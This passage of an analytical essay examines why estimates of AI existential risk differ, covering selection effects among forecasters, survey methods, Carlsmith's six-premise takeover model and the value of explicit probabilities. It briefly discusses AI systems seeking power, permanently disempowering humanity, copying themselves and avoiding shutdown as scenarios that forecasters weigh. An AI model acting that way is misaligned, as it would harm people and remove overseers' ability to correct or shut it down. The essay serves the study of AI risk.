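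Sempere noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, often come to think the risk is higher. He suspects social pressure, because people separated from their normal surroundings become more receptive to many beliefs, true or not. He felt some of this pressure himself when people around him treated Soares's criticism of Carlsmith's method as settled, while he wanted to give it only some weight. Anyone who fully accepts that criticism has to set aside Carlsmith's estimate, which is one of the lower ones.

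The commenter who defended the field thinks the rest of society puts stronger pressure on people to dismiss the risk. The idea that AIs will rise up and kill everyone sounds like science fiction, and the commenter needed time, concrete scenarios and like-minded friends to take it seriously at all. Both views could be right, since a person who moves to the Bay Area leaves one kind of pressure and comes under the other.

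The community has also given skeptical work a hearing. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* aims to move readers toward the lower end of their existing estimates, and Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, hosts the paper on its website.

### Selection in the other direction

A filter that raises the average estimate inside the field also lowers it outside. In the example, the 923 readers who didn't join have an average of 5.4%. If all 1,000 readers had been forecasters, a survey of those who still are would miss the half of the 50% group who left for safety work. Defenders of high estimates can therefore argue that superforecasters are selected too.

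They are right, but the two effects are very unequal in this example. The people who joined are 27 points above the original average, while those who stayed out are only about 2 points below it. A small group can leave a large one without changing its average much, so departures would explain a big gap only if a large share of the worried forecasters had gone.

AI developers may be a better example of reverse selection, with less worried people more likely to take the job. People who think there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone have an excellent reason not to build it, and those who do build it usually have a salary, and often shares, that give them a reason to believe it is safe. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, developers also tend to overestimate AI's power, which would raise their estimates of the risk. Some people also take jobs at AI companies because they are worried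 and want to make the systems safer. Without data, it's hard to tell whether these effects make developers more or less worried overall.

Arguments about financial motives have the same weakness. Safety researchers' jobs depend on the risk being high, while AI companies' profits depend on it being low. Each side can plausibly accuse the other of bias, so the accusation is weak evidence until someone shows how much the motive changes people's estimates.

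The critics are self-selected too. A reader who puts the risk at 3% and finds Carlsmith's report fairly reasonable has little reason to publish a response. People who publish rebuttals are more likely to think the estimates are absurd or the policies based on them are harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, oppose restrictions on AI development, but that is no reason to dismiss their argument about reference classes.

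### The philosophers of religion

Many people in a field could also be worried because the arguments for worry are good. Nearly all evolutionary biologists accept evolution, and hardly anyone thinks this is because only people who already believed in it enter the field. To tell whether selection or good arguments explain the worry, researchers need to know what people thought before they studied the subject.

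In a 2021 survey of researchers working on long-term AI topics at places such as OpenAI and DeepMind, 91% gave at least a 10% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what people intended. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thought that citing this result without a caveat was like citing philosophers of religion to show that most philosophers believe in God.

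In a 2009 survey, 72.8% of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned toward atheism, but 72.3% of the philosophers of religion accepted or leaned toward theism (Skeptic Ink, *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*). The blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) suggested that the specialists believe in God because they understand the arguments best. If that is right, other philosophers are too confident in their atheism. People who think safety researchers are worried because they know the most about AI risk are reasoning the same way.

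The philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and how their beliefs had changed. Adriano Mannino, whose analysis Skeptic Ink reprints, used her results to test the two explanations. The most common reason was to understand a faith they already had, and the next was a religious calling to defend or spread it. Of the 136 people who answered the question about changes in belief, 11.8% had moved to atheism or agnosticism because of philosophy and 8.1% had moved to theism. Studying the arguments made the theist majority slightly smaller, so it can't have created that majority. Mannino concluded that atheists needn't worry about the specialists' opinion.

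But these figures don't show that the arguments favor atheism, because when most people start on one side, more of them can leave it than join it even if the arguments are equally good. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, quotes slightly different numbers from De Cruz, with 17 people losing their religious belief and 13 gaining one, and points out that most respondents were theists. If 100 of them began as believers and 39 as nonbelievers, then 17% of the believers changed sides, compared with 33% of the nonbelievers, which would suggest that the arguments for God were more persuasive. Even if the arguments had no effect and 15% of each group switched at random, about 15 people would lose their belief and only 6 would gain one.

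We can therefore learn a lot from De Cruz's results about where the majority came from, but very little about whether God exists. Because she surveyed people who were still philosophers of religion, she would have missed anyone who had lost their faith and changed subjects. The answers also depend on how well people remember and understand their own reasons. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, warns that philosophers like to think of themselves as rational and probably underreport other influences. Selection also isn't the only factor. In another of her surveys, described in First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012), philosophers rated arguments about God. She first thought the ratings mainly reflected what people already believed, but a closer analysis convinced her that specializing in the subject also made a difference.

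Researchers doing a similar study of AI risk would ask modelers what their estimates were before they read the arguments. They would also have to find people who read the same arguments and lost interest, which would be much harder.

### What agreement is worth

People can acquire a true belief for a bad reason. De Cruz uses the term "irrelevant influence" for something that affects a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. One of her examples comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that most Harvard students rejected. Where the students studied had no bearing on whether the distinction was sound, but one of the two groups may still have been right.

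Roger White, another philosopher whom De Cruz discusses, compares such cases to swallowing a pill that randomly sets your confidence in some claim to 10% or 70%. If you learned you had taken the pill, you should stop trusting your confidence. Joining a community of worried people is a bit like this, but the community also gives its members reasons, which they and others can examine. De Cruz concludes that irrelevant influences definitely shape the views of philosophers of religion, and she tentatively adds that this should worry them.

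Selection makes agreement among modelers much weaker evidence. Suppose 60% of randomly chosen readers would end up worried if the arguments for AI risk were good, and 30% if they were bad. Each worried reader would then double the odds that the arguments are good, and ten who made up their minds independently would multiply those odds by about 1,000 (2 to the tenth power).

If we instead poll members of the field, perhaps 95% would be worried if the arguments were good and 90% if they were bad, because people who are already worried are more likely to join. Finding ten worried members would then multiply the odds that the arguments are good by only about 1.7, assuming they made up their minds independently. People in the field talk to one another, so the true figure would be lower.

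This selection is a reason to give little weight to how many people in the field are worried, but not to cut every estimate from the field by a fixed amount, partly because some forecasters, like Carlsmith, have already tried to allow for it. An employee of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours commented under Sempere's essay that their own estimate of around 5% came from deferring "at a discount" to experts with higher ones.

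How much readers should worry about selection depends on what each number is based on. Carlsmith argues at length for his third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and readers can judge those arguments without knowing anything about his friends. But he writes that his 65% for the first premise, that sufficiently capable AI will be possible and affordable by 2070, comes mainly from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't discuss in the report and which draws on research at Open Philanthropy, his employer. Readers have to take much of that forecast on trust, so they have more reason to worry about selection there. He encourages readers with other forecasts to substitute their own numbers.

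A reader in 2021 who suspected that Carlsmith's circle was overexcited about AI might have halved the 65%, lowering Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to about 2.6%. But AI has advanced so quickly since then that 65% now looks too low.

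## How much do estimates change with who is asked?

The median estimate of the probability of an AI disaster is about 2% in one group of respondents and 70% in another. The two groups answered different questions, which explains part of the difference. But groups that answered the same or nearly the same question also gave very different estimates, and the way researchers found their respondents may explain some of that variation.

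### Two groups of successful forecasters

Samotsvety (the forecasting team that includes Lifland and Sempere) and the XPT's superforecasters both have strong records on short-range questions, but they disagree widely about AI, so a good record doesn't settle what to think about it. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. In the same year, the XPT's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%.

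These are different events. An AI takeover could leave everybody alive, while the XPT's catastrophe requires more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. Samotsvety's question also excluded futures in which another catastrophe comes before very capable AI, which makes its number slightly higher.

Both groups also gave estimates that assumed AGI arrives by 2070, and they defined AGI in almost the same way, so these estimates allow a closer comparison. Samotsvety put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38%. The superforecasters, according to Hadshar, put the chance of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The questions still differed, because some existential catastrophes fall short of extinction and Samotsvety's question had no deadline. But different expectations about when AGI will arrive can't explain a gap this large, because both groups assumed the same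 date.

Lifland collected 11 forecasts from the team, ranging from 3% to 91.5% for the takeover question. He dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The team had mostly invited people with strong records on forecasting websites, but it had added some through social connections, which Lifland says tilted the team toward effective altruism. He therefore calculated a separate figure of 14% for the five forecasters who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined the team. These five thought AGI by 2100 slightly more likely than the whole team did (77% against 73%), so they must have been more hopeful about what happens afterwards.

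In percentage points, leaving out the committed effective altruists closes about half of the gap with the superforecasters. But 14% is still more than six times 2.13%, and if Lifland dropped the two extreme answers here as well, the 14% comes from only three people. Several of those he counted as outsiders had also become more involved in effective altruism since joining the team. Most team members had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, which the team discussed section by section over several weeks, and about five had some expertise in AI. Their higher estimates could come from that reading, their friends, or both.

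### The XPT's experts

The XPT's organizers advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone interested could fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Among the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, almost six times the superforecasters' 2.13%.

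Ties to effective altruism could account for the whole gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters, or for none of it if the experts who had been to meetups answered like their colleagues. The 42% figure for meetup attendance covers experts in every field, but suppose it also holds for the 30 or so AI experts and, as an extreme case, that everyone who had been to a meetup gave a higher estimate for extinction than everyone who hadn't. Without the attendees, the median would drop from 3% to what is now the 29th percentile. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, so the new median would be somewhere around 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

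Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

Another result from the tournament favors the lower numbers. Nobody can grade forecasts for 2100 yet, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar reports the medians of the top-scoring fifth of each group.

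| Forecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (29 or 30) | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

The experts with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other forecasters' answers, put the risk of extinction at less than a tenth of the figure experts in general gave. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting events, this is a good reason to trust the lower estimates. Hadshar mentions some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds for forecasts out to 2100, and the comparison relies on only five experts.

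The scoring may also favor skeptics, because people often assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so someone who thought the risk was tiny and assumed that everyone else did too would have scored well without any special knowledge of AI. Superforecasters had a further advantage because many had spent years discussing forecasts with one another. They predicted other superforecasters' estimates better than the experts did, but were no better at predicting the experts' estimates.

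Results on the tournament's shorter-range questions don't settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

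### Researchers who publish on AI

Most people who write papers on AI don't work on its dangers, so selection for worry should affect their estimates less. The largest source of such estimates is the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers looked for everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading conferences and journals. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. In the invitation, they described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50.

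The survey asked 1,321 of them its general question about extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline, and the median answer was the 5% already mentioned. It asked another 655 people about the next 100 years only, and the median was again 5%.

The 85% who ignored the email may have been less worried than those who responded. On a separate question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If people with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be 23%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 17%, which is less than half the reported share but still about a sixth of the field.

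Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias by comparing public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average, but this hardly matters because the median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. People from Asia also responded a little less often. Researchers who had studied there gave a median of 10%, so the lower response rate probably made the overall result too low.

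None of this shows whether people skipped the survey because of their opinions. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely considered these machines are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because of strong feelings about the subject.

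Grace also considers people who refuse to take part because they dislike the survey or its premise. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up around 10% of those who didn't respond, or nearly 1,600 people. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other nonrespondents think much as the respondents do, the median for the whole field would be at about the respondents' 45th percentile, which Grace says is also 5%. The median is hard to move because many people choose exactly 5%. Grace is defending her own survey, which Open Philanthropy paid for, but this argument doesn't depend on trusting her motives.

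In the survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI risk gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. This may be because thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell which.

They also report a sharper contrast, in which 71% of those who had thought a lot, but only 34% of those who had thought little, gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. These percentages don't fit with the 38% for the whole sample, because together they would mean that almost nobody among the roughly 970 people in between gave a high estimate, so the medians are safer to use.

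### Does familiarity make people worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out what the less worried researchers know. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and 111 answered. The rest of those emailed included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections and the safety researchers at a fellowship in Cambridge. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from that fellowship.

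Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so their answers can't be turned into probabilities. On the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Respondents agreed more about the need for concern, with 77% saying that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

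Many respondents didn't know the standard arguments. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that safety advocates start by explaining the basics.

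But a researcher who thinks the subject is silly has little reason to learn its vocabulary, just as an atheist has less reason to specialize in the philosophy of religion. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. A skeptic could attribute their concern to that unfamiliarity with as much justification as someone who attributes a lack of concern to unfamiliarity with safety research.

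### Why 3% is not a probability

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London got a result that seems very different. In their survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry about AI. AI Impacts notes, in a comparison that favors its own methods, that the survey was 53% larger than the one from 2023. But only 4% of the people contacted responded, and O'Donovan's team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

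Even if everyone had responded, the 3% would be a share of people, not an estimate of risk. People answering an open question about their main worry have to choose one worry over others. Suppose a researcher is certain that AI will spread false information and thinks it 10% likely that AI will kill everyone. She may well name false information, because it is already happening. Another researcher might think extinction 0.1% likely and name it anyway because so much is at stake.

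The two surveys are therefore compatible. Respondents to the 2023 survey could express concern about as many problems as they liked. While 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the median respondent still gave extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) implies in its headline that the other 97% don't worry at all, but the article accepts that people can take catastrophic risk seriously and still worry more about misinformation.

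### A safety summit and a Harvard audience

People who have chosen to work on the problem give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the average 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

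The question covered every cause, so the answers include the risk from nuclear war and pandemics. It also left "disempowerment" open to interpretation. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. Critics within the field complained that the guest list favored one circle of people, so the respondents may not even be typical of safety researchers.

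The audience at the Harvard book event was even more worried. About 180 people attended the public lecture, which Harvard had advertised mainly to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookstore's mailing list. Kestin and Soares received 129 questionnaires before the event and 113 afterwards, and could match 89 people who filled in both. They used a question from the AI Impacts survey but added the assumption that AI companies proceed unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the published medians are the midpoints of those ranges.

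The median was 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. The median exaggerates the change because it can only jump from one midpoint to the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times.

Before the lecture, the audience's average was already 34 points higher than the AI Impacts survey's 16.2%. The extra assumption about AI companies and more than two years of rapid progress in AI probably both raised the audience's estimates. But another result suggests self-selection. Before the lecture, 93% of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Harvard's undergraduate association put the same statement to 273 students in 2024, only about 40% agreed. (In a national poll from 2023, 70% of voters did.) Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, so the comparison isn't exact,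 but people who attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are clearly unusual.

Some people at the event also changed their estimates after hearing the arguments. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, nobody lowered theirs, and the average rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight didn't change their answers and two lowered them. The newcomers may have learned something, or they may have responded to social pressure, since they had just listened to a speaker who wanted them to be worried. Nobody heard a different talk for comparison, so the results can't separate these explanations.

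Familiarity with the subject made no clear difference to the estimates people gave before the lecture. But everyone in the room had chosen to come, so this doesn't show that knowledge has no effect. People who know nothing about AI risk are unlikely to attend unless something has already alarmed them, whereas specialists might come out of professional interest.

### A group can be calm about extinction and worried about accidents

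LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, reaches a wider range of people. Its *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. More than half of the experts were economists or worked at policy think tanks. The superforecasters mostly earned their title in geopolitical forecasting, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, so they were not picked for their views on AI.

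In Wave 9, which the institute ran in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If the superforecasters' 0.88% is an overall forecast, as Robins took it to be, it is slightly lower than the experts' median forecast for slow progress.

The same wave also included a question about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The superforecasters, who were the most pessimistic group on this question, evidently think serious accidents are likely but doubt that one will kill a large part of humanity.

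In the survey that accompanied the XPT, the public's median for extinction from AI was 2% when people answered in percentages, about five times the superforecasters' figure. But the public's median for the smaller disaster was half the superforecasters'. If the groups differed only in how inclined they are to worry about AI, the same group would give the higher estimate for both.

### Selection or knowledge?

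The estimates for large disasters can now be put side by side.

| Group | How people came to take part | Answers | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Record of accurate forecasts | 88 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Email to authors, 15% responded | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
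| XPT AI experts | Volunteered for a tournament on existential risk | 30 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Samotsvety | Invitation, mostly for strong records | 11 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% (a geometric mean of odds) |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Attended a summit and agreed to publication | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
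| Harvard audience, before the event | Chose to attend | 89 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment if companies are unimpeded, no deadline | 50% |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, but only the two XPT groups answered exactly the same question, and their figures differ by a factor of almost six. The Harvard audience and the AI researchers answered nearly the same question, and theirs differ by a factor of ten. In general, groups whose members had to care more about AI risk to take part had higher medians.

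Selection would produce this, but so would knowledge, because people who care about AI risk have usually also read more about it. The only direct estimate of selection is the 11-point difference between the whole Samotsvety team and the members who weren't committed effective altruists. Even there, the two sets of people may have read different things. For the other groups, nobody can say whether selection accounts for most of the gap or hardly any of it.

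To find out, researchers would have to ask people for estimates before they know the arguments, and then decide at random who studies them. They could draw names from a list of scientists and pay enough that nearly everyone drawn takes part. Half would spend perhaps 40 hours on the best arguments from both sides, while the other half studied something unrelated. At the end everyone would give another estimate, including people who had lost interest halfway through.

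Suppose both halves start at 5%. The people who studied something else stay there, those who studied AI risk end at 8%, and people who work on AI safety say 25%. Studying the arguments would then explain about three of the 20 percentage points between ordinary scientists and safety researchers. The rest could come from selection or from years spent among worried colleagues. To distinguish between these two explanations, the researchers would have to follow the participants until some took jobs in AI safety, then check whether those people had been unusually worried at the start.

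Existing studies have parts of this design. LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, so it can detect changes that don't come from new people joining. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53% between the first and eighth waves. But LEAP doesn't assign anyone to study the arguments, so it can't show what caused the change.

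The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a debate between skeptics and worried people in which the median skeptic spent 80 hours over eight weeks. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, while the worried group came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. People recruited for their opposing views may be the least likely to change their minds, so the study is weak evidence of how someone without an opinion would respond to the same 80 hours.

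Field's survey is the only one of these to use random assignment. Each participant rated the same nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. With about 28 people per passage, the survey can detect only a large effect, and a few minutes of reading can't show what years of study would do.

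## Do explicit numbers expose assumptions better than prose does?

Suppose one report calls an AI takeover "a serious risk", and another multiplies six probabilities and arrives at 5%. One reader may take "serious" to mean 1 in 1,000, since the future of humanity is at stake, while another takes it to mean 1 in 3. Both could agree with every sentence of the first report without noticing how much they disagree. Readers of the second report can find the probability they reject, replace it, and see how much the result changes. This defense of doom models holds even if the values are inaccurate, because even a poor guess of 40% gives critics something definite to dispute.

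Carlsmith thinks his premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market, but he prefers rough probabilities to phrases like "significant risk" because the numbers communicate his best guesses and help people disagree with him productively. He refers readers to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) for the disadvantages of vague risk assessments. He would have liked more exact premises, but he warns that very exact ones can leave out important scenarios.

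### "A fair chance of success"

Vague phrases were causing misunderstandings before the debate about AI. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought that a planned invasion by Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but in writing they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report assumed readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable and authorized the Bay of Pigs invasion.

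*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tests whether vagueness makes forecasts less accurate. US intelligence agencies mostly use standard phrases such as "unlikely" and "almost certain", each of which covers a range of probabilities. In 2007, the National Intelligence Council explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Critics of p(doom) make nearly the same objection.

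The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a range, as if the forecaster had used a phrase instead of a number, and measured how much the error grew. For example, if an analyst writes only "we judge that" something will happen, readers learn little more than that she thinks it more likely than not, so forecasts of 60% and 95% both become 75%.

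They measured error with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

| Forecasts rounded to | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ranges in official guidelines from 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
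| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three ranges (low, moderate and high confidence) | 12% | 236% |
| Two ranges ("we judge that" it will or won't happen) | 31% | 562% |

Rounding increased the superforecasters' errors by such large percentages partly because those errors were small. Even on the median question, rounding their forecasts to two ranges increased their error by 142%. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, wrote in an email quoted by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be real, but that in geopolitical forecasting, vague categories discard information from the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters.

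These results apply only partly to AI. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the study can't show that anyone can distinguish 3% from 5% for an event in 2100. The evidence on small probabilities is also mixed. When Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast from 0% to 14% to the middle of that range, the superforecasters' average error rose by 86%. For forecasters in general, it rose by only 3.4%, and on the median question their accuracy improved slightly. Most people may therefore gain little accuracy by making fine distinctions near zero.

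But phrases can also hide disagreements. On the scale with seven equal ranges, the lowest is called "remote". The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, the AI experts' 3% and Carlsmith's 5% for his own scenario would all fall into it, so a reader could not tell that these people disagreed.

### Two reviewers who both said 2%

Before the superforecasters saw Carlsmith's report, a dozen other people reviewed it, and most gave their own values for his premises. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both put the overall risk at 2%, and they would have seemed to agree if they had given only that figure.

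Wallace thought there was a 10% chance that anyone would be able to build the kind of AI Carlsmith describes by 2070. If people did build it and Carlsmith's other conditions held, Wallace thought there was a 95% chance it would seek power in ways that cause enormous damage. The anonymous reviewer gave the first premise 90% and the second 10%.

The difference would matter if such AI became possible and affordable next year. Wallace's estimate should then rise to about 17%, the product of his remaining values, while the anonymous reviewer's should rise only to about 2.5%. Someone who knew only that both had said 2% couldn't have predicted this. The reviewers could have explained their positions in prose, and they did write reviews, but the numbers make the contrast easy to find and show how much it matters.

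### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, gave their own probabilities for his premises. They worked alone at first, but later they could question one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. They gave final answers in May 2023.

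The last column of the table shows what Carlsmith's total of 5.1% would become if he adopted the superforecasters' median for that premise and kept his other five values.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's total with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build the relevant kind of AI | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
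| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters' estimates for each premise show where they disagreed with Carlsmith, which their overall risk estimate of 1% does not. They were more worried than he was about the first three premises, including those about how capable AI will become and how hard it will be to make safe. Those three have a combined probability of 42% on their values and 21% on his. The superforecasters' lower overall estimate came from their view of what happens next. Even if systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, they thought it only 5% likely that humanity would go on to lose control permanently.

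A safety researcher who wanted to change the superforecasters' minds would therefore do better to argue about whether governments and companies could contain a system that was already causing harm than to prove that safe AI is hard to build. Skeptics who want to reassure Carlsmith should also focus on containment, because adopting the superforecasters' fifth value would cut his estimate by seven eighths.

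Separate premises also let readers accept only part of a group's opinion. Carlsmith thinks the sixth premise is largely a question of ethics, because it concerns how bad it would be if AI systems permanently took power from humans. A record of predicting elections doesn't make someone an authority on ethics. A reader who trusts the superforecasters on the first five premises but agrees with Carlsmith on the sixth can multiply their five probabilities by his 95%, which gives about 0.5%.

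### Three totals from one group

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their median estimate of the overall risk was 1%. On a separate question about losing control of AGI, their median was 6%. They seem to have given three answers to the same question, the highest almost 30 times the lowest.

Most of the gap between 1% and 6% comes from how the questions were worded. The 1% covers catastrophes by 2070 in which all six premises hold. The 6% covers any existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2200, and is conditional on AGI existing by 2070. The superforecasters gave AGI by that date a 40% chance, so the 6% implies a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and loss of control causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. A 1% risk by 2070 is consistent with a 2.4% risk by 2200.

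The gap between 0.2% and 1% could arise even if every forecaster were consistent, because multiplying medians doesn't give the median of the products. Suppose three people answer two questions. One says 90% and 10%, another says 10% and 90%, and the third says 10% and 10%. The median answer to each question is 10%, and the two medians multiply to 1%. But two of the three people gave answers that multiply to 9%, so the median product is 9%. The difference can also go the other way. In the superforecasters' first round, their medians multiplied to about 0.9%, while their median overall estimate was 0.3%.

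Some reviewers did seem to contradict themselves, though. Most of the overall estimates from September 2022 roughly match the product of the reviewer's own values, but one superforecaster gave values that multiply to 0.4% and an overall estimate of 15%. Another gave values that multiply to less than 0.01% and an overall estimate of 5%. These two may have misread a premise or included other kinds of disaster. A third gave two incompatible overall estimates, "20% or around 0%".

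The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance but gave the kind of AI Carlsmith described an 80% chance. The definitions differ, so both numbers could be right, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap. He would have had no reason to ask if the superforecasters had written only that advanced AI was "fairly likely" this century.

### Searching for the disagreement

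The Forecasting Research Institute held a debate between 11 skeptics and 11 worried people to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' hardly moved. Many participants said the arguments weren't why their estimates changed.

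The worried group and the skeptics did learn where they differed. Both expected powerful AI this century. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

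One of the best cruxes due to be settled by 2030 was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' answers implied that settling this question would close the 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 percentage points on average. The institute points out that no single question is likely to settle a large disagreement, because if one could, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

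The two sides also cared about different evidence. The skeptics wanted to see real harm or attempts by AI to gain power, while the questions most likely to change the worried group's minds were mostly about progress in making AI do what people intend. A successful demonstration could therefore persuade one side with almost no effect on the other.

The institute used a related method in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, then turned the events that would change their minds into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and what they would think the risk of extinction was if it did or didn't happen.

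The researchers ranked the questions by how much the answers would change a forecaster's estimate on average. To see the basic idea, suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1% and thinks a certain kind of AI accident is 10% likely. If she would raise her estimate to 5.5% after the accident and lower it to 0.5% without it, her average change is 0.9 percentage points (0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5). It would be less useful to ask about an accident that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, because her average change would be about 0.1 points.

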